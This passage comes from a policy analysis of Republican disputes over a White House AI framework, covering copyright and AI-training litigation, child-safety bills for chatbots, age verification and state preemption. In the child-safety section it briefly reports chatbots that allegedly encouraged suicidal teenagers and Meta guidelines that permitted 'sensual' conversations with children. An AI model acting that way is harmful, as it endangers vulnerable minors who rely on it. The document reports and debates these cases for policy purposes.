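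The framework also doesn't settle what would happen to state laws like Tennessee's. Lee has argued for a single federal rule because state laws could be inconsistent and too broad. The 2025 version of NO FAKES would replace many state rules but spare replica laws that existed at the start of that year. This exemption would preserve the ELVIS Act, which a Tennessee senator would probably have insisted on.

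By March 2026, committees had generally not taken up the earlier bills included in Blackburn's draft. There was also no general federal law on digital replicas, as is clear from the White House's request for one. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in 2025, covers only intimate images.

### Three Republican positions on training

Blackburn's draft would take the central question in dozens of lawsuits away from judges, which the White House asks Congress not to do. Under the draft, copying or processing copyrighted works without authorization to train or develop AI "does not constitute fair use". Alston & Bird adds that the provisions would also rule out fair use for certain derivative uses. Her office presents the provision as making the law "clear" rather than changing it, and plaintiffs would surely try to use that wording in cases already pending.

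The draft would also help copyright owners find out whether they have a case. An owner who swears to a good-faith belief that a developer used her work could obtain an administrative subpoena for the developer's training records. The White House's request to Congress leaves this kind of disclosure rule in doubt. The rule might matter as much as the fair use clause to a songwriter with no access to a company's servers.

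In July 2025, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act. It would let people sue companies that train AI on their copyrighted works or personal data without express prior consent. Blackburn would remove AI companies' fair use defense under copyright law, whereas Hawley would create a separate federal right to sue, to which fair use would not obviously be a defense. His bill is also broader than hers because it covers personal data. In July 2025 he also held a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI companies' use of pirated books.

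Trump had been moving the other way. In 2025 he said that paying for every article or book used in training was "not doable" for a successful AI program. The administration worries that American developers would bear a cost that Chinese developers would not. This argument is serious but weaker than its supporters suggest, because the same reasoning would excuse AI companies from paying for electricity or engineers, which nobody proposes. A better version is that finding and paying millions of owners could cost more than the works are worth to the developer. Collective licensing is the usual answer to that problem, which may be why the White House included it.

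The split partly follows constituencies. Blackburn represents Nashville's music industry, while Hawley had made opposition to large technology companies a major part of his politics. It also follows an older division among conservatives, between those who think of copyright as property and those who see it as a government restriction on business. Both senators sit on the Judiciary Committee, which handles copyright. Leaving training to the courts, rather than taking a clear position in legislation, therefore spared the White House a fight on a committee where two Republicans opposed it.

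### How creators and the industry replied

The Copyright Alliance, which represents creators and copyright businesses, welcomed both Republican plans in one statement. Its chief executive, Keith Kupferschmid, praised the White House for leaving fair use to the courts and noted that the Supreme Court had called "bright-line rules" inappropriate in such cases (Copyright Alliance, 2026). He then thanked Blackburn and "especially" applauded the parts of her draft on AI training.

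Those parts contain a bright-line rule. Having Congress decide fair use for all unauthorized training at once is hard to reconcile with having judges decide it case by case. The statement makes sense as lobbying, since the Alliance would gain from Blackburn's rule and could accept the White House's restraint. Kupferschmid also credited the administration with recognizing that free-market AI licensing is "crucial" to the creative economy. This was a generous reading, since the White House had only asked Congress to consider making such licensing possible.

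Senator Marsha Blackburn's office later gathered more support for her bill. Its announcement, *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), lists advocates for the creative community among the backers in April.

The most pointed criticism of Blackburn's draft came from technology think tanks. In *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation lists the fair use clause among the provisions it considers likely to do irreparable damage to American technological leadership. In *Blackburn's Discussion Draft Is Not a Serious Starting Point*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2026) calls the whole draft "a mood board" for old grievances against large technology companies. The foundation leans right, so its criticism shows that conservatives outside Congress were also divided.

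Companies and trade groups argued over AI training mostly in court. Three technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, NetChoice and TechNet, backed OpenAI and Microsoft in the New York litigation. So did the American Library Association, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favor wide access to their work. Record labels, publishers, the Writers Guilds and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA took the other side. Most organized creators want to be paid for training, but the dispute is not simply between artists and technology companies, since libraries and some authors support OpenAI.

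### What the courts had decided by late 2026

The White House says without qualification that training AI on copyrighted works is lawful. By the fall of 2026, courts had drawn distinctions that this statement leaves out, especially about how a developer obtained the works and what it built with them.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled on a suit by authors against Anthropic. As Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains, he found that training the company's models on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic had won on the question that interested the rest of the industry, but it still faced a trial over the library. It settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, which LexisNexis describes as the largest known copyright payout in US history. The settlement received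 final approval on 20 July 2026, according to Everything PR News' *The Lawsuit War Room* (2026).

Anthropic paid that sum because of how it had acquired the books, so it is misleading to call it the price of AI training, as people often do. On Alsup's reasoning, a company that bought and scanned the same books would have owed their authors nothing beyond the purchase price.

Days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in a similar suit but expressed nearly the opposite view. He thought that training without permission would be illegal in many cases, because a model can flood the market with competing works even if it never copies a sentence, a theory lawyers call market dilution. Meta won because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence of this. In a table of cases, the law professor Jorge Contreras summarizes the holding as "usually not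 fair use" and attributes Meta's win to the plaintiffs' poor lawyering (Contreras 2026). As of July 2026, a trial on other issues in the case was still pending.

In February, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) saw a judicial consensus developing that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, with sharp disagreement about other issues. That seems a fair summary of the early rulings. But the consensus covered only the first of the four fair use factors, and a court can agree that training is transformative and still rule for the copyright owner because of market harm.

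The clearest defeat for an AI developer came on 29 September 2026, when the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled against ROSS Intelligence in a case brought by Thomson Reuters. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a court opinion. ROSS wanted to build a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from opinions. A contractor it hired used thousands of headnotes to write the questions in about 25,000 training memos. Each memo paired a question with four to six passages, graded from "great" to "irrelevant", and ROSS trained its system on the memos.

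The trial judge found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its use was not fair. The appeals court agreed. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" about a company that wanted to compete directly with the one it copied. ROSS had argued that it used the headnotes only for training and did not republish them. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the court treated training as an intermediate step toward a competing product and found the use "minimally transformative at best".

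This ruling complicates the framework's distinction between inputs and outputs. ROSS lost because of its inputs, even though its system showed users only passages from judicial opinions, which anyone may copy. After the ruling, the administration's statement that training does not violate copyright law was too broad if taken literally.

It is less certain how far the ruling applies to chatbots. The judges noted that ROSS's system was not generative AI, meaning that it did not write anything new. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expected litigants to test the ruling's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argued that it should concern generative AI companies. But a general-purpose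 chatbot has far more uses than ROSS's search engine did, so its developer can more easily claim a transformative purpose. The ruling would be most useful to plaintiffs such as newspapers, who can argue that people now ask a chatbot for the news instead of reading it on their sites.

### The OpenAI case and the government's brief

The New York Times makes that argument in its December 2023 suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The Authors Guild had sued OpenAI three months earlier. In April 2025 a dozen such cases were combined before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, and in September 2026 the parties asked him to decide fair use without a trial. OpenAI and Microsoft say their models learn from the works without reproducing them. The publishers say the companies copied without a license to build products that compete with the originals.

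The amounts at stake could be much larger than Anthropic's settlement. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works. Copyright law normally sets minimum damages of $750 for each infringed work that the owner registered in time. If all of those works qualified, the minimum would be $8.1 billion. Many probably would not, for instance because a court might count a whole newspaper issue as one work.

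On 1 September the Justice Department sided with OpenAI, arguing to Stein that training language models on copyrighted works is fair use. It did so in a statement of interest, a brief that gives the government's view on a private lawsuit. The department wrote that the public benefits "far outweigh any competitive harm", according to ABC News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026). It also argued that requiring "paid licensing" would put American AI companies at a disadvantage (Albanese, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*, 2026). The Times replied that the administration was siding with trillion-dollar companies against the creators whose work they had taken.

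The brief showed that the administration would try to influence the courts' decision itself, though it had asked Congress not to. This does not break any promise in the framework, because the request applied only to Congress, and a judge is free to ignore the government's opinion. But creators' groups that had welcomed the White House's deference to the courts in March had reason to think it was worth less than they had believed. In the earlier example, a brief that lowered a company's chance of losing from 30% to 20% would cut the price of a license by $10 million.

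The department did keep to the framework's distinction between training and outputs. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, Sag (2026), a law professor who thinks the brief "mostly gets it right", notes that it separates training from any infringing text a model later produces. The department was less clear on licensing. Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, report that it called licensing cumbersome but took no position on whether a licensing system was feasible. In March the White House had asked Congress to consider helping to build such a system.

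Fischer and Flynn's sources also said that the filing had surprised both the Patent and Trademark Office and the Copyright Office. Shira Perlmutter, the Copyright Office's longtime director, was in court over Trump's decision to fire her in May 2025. Her office had published its more equivocal view of training that same month. In November, Democrats in Congress asked whether outside companies had influenced the department's position (Fischer (2026), in *Scoop*).

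Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals on 6 November. The former Republican senator Rick Santorum was among those supporting OpenAI and Microsoft. The parties had finished their own written arguments by 24 November, when the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reported that the court had not yet scheduled a hearing. The losing side will almost certainly appeal, so it could take years for the courts to resolve the issue if Congress waits for them.

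## How do Republicans differ over protecting children from AI?

Most Republicans who work on the subject agree that chatbots can harm children, but they disagree about who should prevent it. Hawley would ban companies from offering some chatbots to minors. Blackburn would make companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care. Cruz and the main House bill would rely more on parents and require companies to give them information and controls. The White House's position is closest to Cruz's, although its recommendations are loose enough for Hawley and Blackburn to find some support in them.

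### What the White House asks for

In Part I of the framework, the White House asks Congress to give parents tools for managing their children's privacy settings, screen time, accounts and exposure to content. It also asks Congress to require features that protect children from sexual exploitation and self-harm, and to confirm that existing child privacy protections apply to AI, including limits on collecting children's data to train models or target advertisements.

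Under the White House framework, AI services that minors are likely to use would have to adopt age assurance, meaning any method of establishing that a user is old enough, from a parent's statement to an identity check. The requirement is supposed to be "commercially reasonable" and protect privacy. The framework's only example is parental attestation, in which a parent vouches for the child's age. Attestation is cheap and reveals little about the family, but a 13-year-old could probably get around it by using a second email address to pose as her parent.

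The White House also tells Congress to avoid ambiguous standards about permissible content and "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation. It does not define open-ended liability, but Blackburn's duty of care is the obvious candidate, because a company under such a duty cannot know in advance which precautions will satisfy a judge. She could answer that her main children's bill limits liability by listing the harms it covers and leaving enforcement to public officials. The White House may have accepted a similar argument. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) reports that by late June the White House was working with Blackburn on a package that included that bill.

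### The evidence of harm

Legislators rely mostly on individual cases. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes a girl who started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. In September 2025 Hawley's Judiciary subcommittee heard from the mother of Sewell Setzer and the father of Adam Raine, two boys who had died by suicide. Setzer, 14, had grown attached to a character on the companion service Character.AI, and Raine, 16, had confided in ChatGPT. Both families sued. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death.

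Such cases cannot show how often chatbots cause harm, or whether they raise the overall risk of suicide. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers said they had used an AI companion at least once. When use is that common, most teenagers who die by suicide will have used one even if companions have no effect. Lonely or depressed teenagers may also be more likely to seek out a chatbot. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare similar teenagers over time, some who used companions and some who did not.

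The conversation logs in some lawsuits are better evidence because they show what the chatbot wrote, though they cannot prove what a child would have done without the chatbot. But a chatbot that encourages a suicidal child has failed by any reasonable standard, and legislators do not need a population study to prohibit that.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's written internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages. Hawley opened an investigation into the policy.

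This evidence makes a good case for rules against particular outputs, such as sexual conversations with minors or encouragement to self-harm. The case for keeping every minor away from companion chatbots is weaker, because it depends on whether companions do more harm than good overall, which nobody has shown either way. Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, makes a similar distinction in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), which recommends parental controls and safeguards against documented harms and opposes blanket bans.

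### The March verdicts and Section 230

The two jury verdicts during the week of the Axios summit concerned social media, not chatbots, but they mattered to the AI debate because the plaintiffs had found a way around Section 230.

A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that the company had broken state law by misleading users about safety and failing to protect children, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). More than 2,000 suits related to the Los Angeles negligence verdict against Meta and YouTube were pending. The Los Angeles verdict gives both sides in those suits a better idea of what the cases might be worth, though it does not bind the juries.

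Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a stranger's post about extreme dieting makes a girl ill, she generally cannot sue the platform for carrying it. But the company itself designed the endless feed that kept showing her such posts and the notifications that brought her back at midnight, so she can argue that she is suing over a defective product and not over anyone's speech.

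For example, in 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California let parents sue Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Their sons had died in a high-speed car crash shortly after one of them opened the filter. The judges reasoned that Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product was separate from its role as a publisher. The parents' claim did not depend on the content of any message.

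Social media feeds are a harder case than the speed filter. Platforms argue that nobody would become addicted to an endless feed of blank pages, so the harm must come at least partly from the posts. The plaintiffs in Los Angeles overcame that argument before a jury, but appeals judges could still distinguish design from publishing differently. The New Mexico claim about misleading users is less vulnerable to the argument because it concerns Meta's own statements.

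The second phase of the New Mexico case, due to start on 4 May, could allow a judge to impose on one company much of what Congress was still debating for all companies. Axios reported that the court-ordered changes could include effective age verification, an end to encrypted messages on WhatsApp and an independent child safety monitor.

Section 230 may not be much of an obstacle in the case of chatbots, because the company's own model, rather than another user, generates the replies. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the provision as members of the House, have said that it does not cover generative AI. Courts have not settled the question, and a company could argue that a reply only repeats text from elsewhere.

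Blackburn's proposal to end Section 230 would therefore change more for social media than for AI. Congress passed Section 230 partly in response to a 1995 New York ruling that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, in part because it screened what people wrote. A service that screened nothing faced less legal risk. Without Section 230, companies might again have to choose between removing anything risky and removing almost nothing. Supporters of repeal reply that other industries operate without special protection from lawsuits. The White House framework does not mention Section 230, which suggests that the administration did not want this fight in an AI bill.

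### A duty of care

Blackburn is pursuing the duty of care mainly through the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which she sponsors with Blumenthal. An earlier version passed the Senate 91–3 in 2024 but did not pass the House.

The Senate's 2026 version of the Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to use reasonable care, when designing any feature, to prevent and mitigate certain harms to minors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), these include sexual exploitation, eating disorders, suicidal behavior, compulsive use, and depression or anxiety related to compulsive use. The bill covers social media, online video games, messaging apps and video streaming services that minors are likely to use.

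Suppose a video app automatically plays one clip after another, and the company's own research shows that many 14-year-olds watch until 3 a.m. Under the Senate bill, the company would have to consider whether a reasonable designer would turn autoplay off at night, add a stopping point or redesign the feed. A setting buried in a menu might not be enough. If the company did nothing, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state attorney general could sue it.

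KOSA was written for platforms where people share content or communicate, so it probably would not cover a stand-alone chatbot. The duty in Blackburn's AI draft matters separately because it would apply to AI developers. Hawley has gone further on lawsuits. In September 2025 he and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people harmed by an AI system bring product liability claims against its developer in federal court. Private suits are harder for a company to predict than action by a few dozen officials, so the AI LEAD Act is a better example than KOSA of what the White House seems to fear.

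The main objection to KOSA's duty of care is that it would lead to censorship. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* that David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Senate bill "a dangerous assault on free speech". A platform that could be held liable for a teenager's depression has a reason to hide gloomy posts, including ones that help people recover. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, replies in *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids' Online Safety Right* that the bill regulates how companies design their products, not what people may say.

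That reply is convincing for autoplay, which keeps children awake whatever the clips are about, but less so for eating disorders. A recommendation system contributes to an eating disorder by showing certain videos, and the company cannot fix the design without deciding which videos are harmful. Judges might therefore uphold the duty for some of the listed harms and reject it for others.

An industry source also told Roll Call that the House bill's "reasonable" standard was more familiar, while the Senate bill's duty of care was less tested. This is a bit odd, since the Senate bill uses the words "reasonable care," which is the ordinary standard in negligence cases. Applying that standard to psychological harms across a platform with millions of users would be new and difficult, but that is an objection to the list of harms more than to the standard.

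### Parental controls and disclosure

House Republicans had removed the duty of care from their version of KOSA by the time the Energy and Commerce Committee approved it on 5 March 2026 in a party-line vote. Biometric Update's *House Republicans gut KOSA as they advance new child safety bill* reported critics' view that the rewrite lacked strong enforcement. On the morning of the Axios summit, Bloomberg Government's *Kids Online Safety Bills Hit Hurdles in Congress* (2026) warned that disagreements between House and Senate Republicans could derail the legislation. So this part of the rift that Axios described existed before the framework.

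The House version is part of a larger package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. In June, Guthrie and the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, agreed on a compromise that added privacy protections and let states keep stricter laws. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, writes that House leaders removed the most polarizing elements to secure a bipartisan consensus. But the bill already lacked a duty of care when only Republicans were voting for it, so the need for Democratic support cannot fully explain the omission.

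Instead of a duty of care, the House bill would require platforms to maintain "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against four kinds of harm: severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, the sale of drugs and similar products, and financial deception. Suicide and eating disorders are not on that list. Platforms would also have to:

- let parents see and change a child's privacy settings, limit time on the platform and restrict purchases;
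- give minors safeguards, including limits on features that encourage compulsive use;
- make the most protective parental setting the default for a child;
- answer reports of harm within ten days, and hire an outside auditor every year.

In the autoplay example, the company would have to provide a way to limit the feature for users it knows are minors. That requirement is more definite than the Senate bill's, and the company could more easily show that it had complied once it had provided the control and the required policies.

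The package would also require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, as Politico's *Kids’ safety package wins House approval* (2026) reported, and give parents new controls over them. The FTC would enforce the act, and state attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents, but parents would gain no new right to sue.

Some critics think this would be worse than doing nothing. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, said the House bill would shield companies in court, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Cantwell said companies could use it to get cases like the two March verdicts thrown out. But the bill would help them less than that. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), it expressly preserves state contract, tort and product liability law, and the Los Angeles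 jury found negligence, which is a tort. A company could still tell a jury that it had done everything Congress asked, which might persuade some jurors but would not end the case.

A better criticism is that parental controls work only if parents use them and companies build them properly. A busy parent may never open the settings. The Congressional Research Service cites a study that found some platforms' child safety features do not work as described. The House bill's default settings and audits are sensible responses to these problems, but an auditor can more easily confirm that a control exists than that it protects children.

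Cruz has applied the same approach to chatbots in the Senate. His CHATBOT Act would require a parent's consent before a teenager could open an account. It would also require family accounts that let parents oversee their children's use. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, AI companies would also have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or facilitating suicidal thoughts. The companies would refer suicidal children to crisis services and, where a family account exists, notify the parents.

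Another bill would restrict how long a chatbot may remember a minor's conversations. In a debate over it, Cruz argued that parents should be able to choose a longer period, because a chatbot that remembers earlier lessons is more useful for learning a language. Cantwell replied that unlimited memory was a risk to children. In Cruz's view, parents should decide how much risk is acceptable, whereas Hawley would have Congress decide for every family.

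### Hawley's ban

Hawley introduced the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) in October 2025 with Blumenthal and 18 other senators. Seven of the 20 were Republicans, including Blackburn and Tom Cotton of Arkansas. The bill would ban companies from letting anyone under 18 use an AI companion, even with a parent's permission.

The original bill would also have required every user of almost any general chatbot to verify their age. The Judiciary Committee narrowed that requirement to companion chatbots in April 2026. The amended text defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. It must do so either by showing persistent signs of affection or responding to the user's emotional disclosures, or by having a lasting persona and presenting itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

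A company that offers AI companions would have to freeze every existing account on the day the law took effect, 180 days after enactment. It could restore an account only after establishing with reasonable certainty that the user was an adult, and it would have to recheck users' ages periodically. Every chatbot, companion or not, would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is not human, and none could claim to be a licensed therapist, doctor or lawyer.

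The bill also creates two crimes that apply to all chatbots. A company could not knowingly or recklessly offer a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct, or one that solicits, induces or coerces them to commit suicide, injure themselves or commit violence. Each offense would carry a fine of up to $250,000. These rules are narrower than a duty of care because a company that was merely careless would not be guilty of a crime.

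The US Attorney General could seek civil penalties of up to $250,000 for each violation of the ban or the disclosure rules. If a court counted each minor allowed to use a companion as a violation, a company with 1,000 such users could face up to $250 million in penalties. State attorneys general could ask a court to stop a violation but could not collect those penalties. Hawley's bill gives parents no right to sue, so summaries of the Republican split are misleading when they group it with proposals to make companies liable to families, as they tend to do. Hawley also supports such proposals.

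The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) accepts that some chatbots have had troubling conversations with minors but opposes the bill. It gives the examples of a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child and an isolated teenager who uses a chatbot to practice talking to people. EFF also worries that a customer service chatbot that responds sympathetically to a frustrated user might count as a companion.

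The bill exempts software that can respond only within a narrow purpose, which probably covers most customer service chatbots. The definition is a bigger problem for general assistants. If a 16-year-old tells ChatGPT that other students are bullying her and it replies sympathetically over several weeks, it has responded to emotional disclosures and perhaps simulated an emotional interaction. OpenAI's lawyers could not be sure that this fell outside the ban. They might advise the company to verify everyone's age, exclude minors or make the assistant colder, and a colder assistant could leave a distressed teenager worse off.

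Hawley's best reply is that parental controls depend on parents knowing what is happening, and several parents who have campaigned for the bill say they did not know. He could add that the law already bars minors from buying alcohol, whatever their parents think. But the evidence has not yet shown that AI companions are dangerous enough to treat like alcohol.

### Age assurance

Hawley's bill has by far the strictest age checks of the Republican proposals, including those from House Republicans who favor disclosure and controls. A company could not simply ask users to enter a birth date. It would need something like a government ID, a bank record, or an app store account whose owner had already shown identification.

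Neither version of KOSA requires age verification, and both contain a clause saying so. The part of the House package that explicitly requires age checks applies to pornography websites. Senate Republicans also support that idea. Their similar bill won a 15–13 party-line vote in the Commerce Committee in August, but the committee must vote again because too few members were present.

Cruz and the House sponsors want to use age to give teenagers safer settings, while Hawley wants to use it to exclude them. Suppose a service has a million users, a tenth of them minors, and its software misjudges the age of 5% of each group. It will treat 45,000 adults as minors and 5,000 minors as adults. If age only determines the settings, the 45,000 adults will be inconvenienced. Under a ban, they will lose access until they prove their age, and the 5,000 minors will get a product that Congress has barred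 them from using. A ban therefore gives the company a strong reason to demand documents from everyone.

This is also why the White House's example of parental attestation fits badly with Hawley's GUARD Act. If a parent states that her son is 15, a system like Cruz's could turn on protective settings, but under the GUARD Act her statement would only confirm that he may not use the product.

The House bill could still lead to age checks. Its version of KOSA applies when a platform knows or "should have known" that a user is a minor. The Congressional Research Service explains that courts would probably ask what a reasonably diligent company would have learned. Joe Mullin of EFF expects platforms to protect themselves by checking driver's licenses and passports or scanning faces. The Senate's standard, which covers knowledge "fairly implied" by objective circumstances, creates a similar incentive,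 though its sponsors would have the FTC publish guidance on what it means.

Age checks put personal data at risk. NetChoice, the technology trade group, told Roll Call that the GUARD Act would force AI companies to store sensitive information in "honeypots" for criminals. The bill would let companies collect only the minimum data, require them to encrypt it when sending it, and bar them from sharing or selling it. But they could keep it for as long as they reasonably needed it to comply with the law, and the $250,000 penalties would give them a reason to keep proof that they had checked users' ages.

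The constitutional question is open. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify age. Some courts have applied a much stricter test to limits on minors' access to other online platforms and struck them down. A companion chatbot is not pornography, so Hawley cannot simply rely on the Texas case. He might not need it if courts decide that a chatbot's output is not protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing the Setzer family's suit, declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage.

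A few Republicans reject age checks on principle. Thomas Massie, a libertarian-leaning congressman from Kentucky, called the House package a "dangerous" anti-privacy bill. His objection would apply more strongly to Hawley's bill.

### The bills and the votes

| | House version of KOSA | Senate version of KOSA | GUARD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main requirement** | Reasonable policies against four kinds of harm, plus parental controls | Reasonable care in design to prevent a longer list of harms | No AI companions for minors |
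| **Services covered** | Social platforms built around users' posts | Social media, games, messaging and video streaming | AI companions, with some rules for all chatbots |
| **Age verification** | Not required | Not required | Required for companions |
| **Enforcement** | FTC and state attorneys general | FTC and state attorneys general | US Attorney General, with state attorneys general able to seek court orders |
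| **Main vote in 2026** | Passed the House 267–117 on 29 June, as part of the KIDS Act | Approved by the Senate Commerce Committee by voice vote on 5 August | Approved by the Senate Judiciary Committee 22–0 on 30 April |

House leaders brought up the KIDS Act under a fast-track procedure that requires the support of two-thirds of those voting. It received 267 of 384 votes, 11 more than it needed. In *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, 2026), the two senators called the bill "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability". Blackburn had already made the duty of care a condition of her support. Guthrie called the House bill "an important milestone — not a finish line", which left room to negotiate.

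The votes only partly fit a division between a strict Senate and a lenient House. All 22 members of the Judiciary Committee voted for Hawley's ban, including Cruz, whose own bill would let parents make exceptions to it. In August, Cruz's committee approved both his CHATBOT Act and Blackburn's KOSA without a recorded objection. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, introduced a House companion to the GUARD Act on the day of the Judiciary vote, according to *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (Representative Blake Moore's office, 2026).

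Other Senate Republicans wanted something between a ban and parental controls. Jon Husted of Ohio joined Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, on a bill that would require parental safeguards and stop chatbots from having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Such a rule would target the behavior that worries Hawley without requiring anyone to decide whether a whole product is a companion. It seems the most promising compromise, although companies would still need some idea of which users are children.

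A senator can easily vote for several overlapping children's bills in committee, so these votes may overstate how much Republicans agree. Senators would have to choose only when one text reached the floor. To bring about that choice, Hawley demanded that the Senate majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota, schedule an immediate vote on the GUARD Act and threatened to force the issue if necessary, according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*. Cruz said after the August votes that he would try to pass his committee's bills on the Senate floor and keep negotiating with the House. As far as public reports show, the full Senate had not voted on the GUARD Act or the new version of KOSA by early December.

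## Which state laws would be overridden, and which Republicans object?

Several states already regulate chatbots for children, so any federal child safety law would have to work alongside those laws or replace them. Part VII of the framework, on preemption, is meant to determine which state AI laws survive. Under it, states would lose most of their power over how companies build AI models but keep control of zoning. Much of their remaining power over AI would depend on how Congress and judges interpret a few undefined words. Some of the Republicans who object would accept preemption in return for strong federal protections, while others do not want Congress to override the states at all.

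### What states would keep

The White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but to leave three kinds of state power alone.

States could keep enforcing laws of general applicability, which bind everyone and do not single out AI. A state could still prosecute a man for fraud if he cloned a grandson's voice to trick a grandmother out of her savings, just as it could if he had imitated the voice himself. The White House includes enforcement against AI developers as well as users, so a state could sue a chatbot company for false advertising under its ordinary consumer protection law.

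The framework would also leave in place zoning laws and rules on a state government's own use of AI, in areas such as policing and public education. For instance, a state could forbid its police to use facial recognition. Kratsios said at the Axios summit that states could do "anything they would like" when buying AI for themselves.

The White House gives up little with this last concession, because the Constitution already limits Congress's power to tell state governments how to run their own offices. But the concession might give states more influence than the White House intended. California, for example, could refuse to buy from any developer that did not publish its safety tests. A developer that wanted the contract would have to publish them, and people in every state could read them.

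### What states would lose

The White House also wants to bar states from regulating three areas. One is AI development, which it does not define but calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security.

States also could not "unduly burden" the use of AI for something that would be lawful without it. For example, a landlord may choose among rental applications herself, as long as she obeys housing discrimination laws. If a state requires her to test software for bias before using it to rank the same applications, it gives her an extra duty only because she uses AI. Nearly every law written for AI adds a duty of this kind, so the clause could override almost all of them or very few, depending on what "unduly" means.

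Finally, states could not penalize AI developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". If a criminal used a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, a state could jail the criminal but not fine the chatbot's developer. The principle is sensible, since nobody fines a carmaker when bank robbers escape in one of its cars. But the law sometimes punishes a supplier who ignores an obvious danger, such as a bar that keeps serving a drunk customer who then drives home. The clause makes no exception for developers that were careless or even knew what their customers were doing.

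The clause also conflicts with the first item on the White House's list of protected powers. Every state has laws against helping someone else commit a crime. These are laws of general applicability, so states could enforce them against AI developers, but that would penalize developers for a third party's conduct. The White House does not say which clause prevails, or whether "penalize" covers damages paid to victims as well as fines.

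Blackburn's draft does nearly the opposite. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the draft would let state attorneys general, private plaintiffs and the US Attorney General sue developers over defective designs and failures to warn. Some of those suits would surely involve misuse that the developer could have foreseen.

### A companion chatbot law

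California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026 and covers the kind of product that Hawley wants to keep from minors. A company that offers such a chatbot must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, repeat this at least every three hours with a reminder to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

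Hawley told the Axios summit that the framework carved out state child safety laws, so he would expect California's companion law to survive. But the exemption in the text is narrower. In Part I, the White House asks Congress not to preempt "generally applicable laws protecting children", citing as an example a ban on child sexual abuse material, even where AI generates the material. Such a ban applies to photographers as well as AI companies, whereas California's law applies only to AI and so is not generally applicable in the usual sense of the phrase.

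Part VII is less clear. It would protect laws of general applicability, "including particular laws to protect children". Hawley could argue that a law written specifically for chatbots is a "particular" law, but that reading fits the grammar poorly, because whatever follows "including" should be an example of a law of general applicability.

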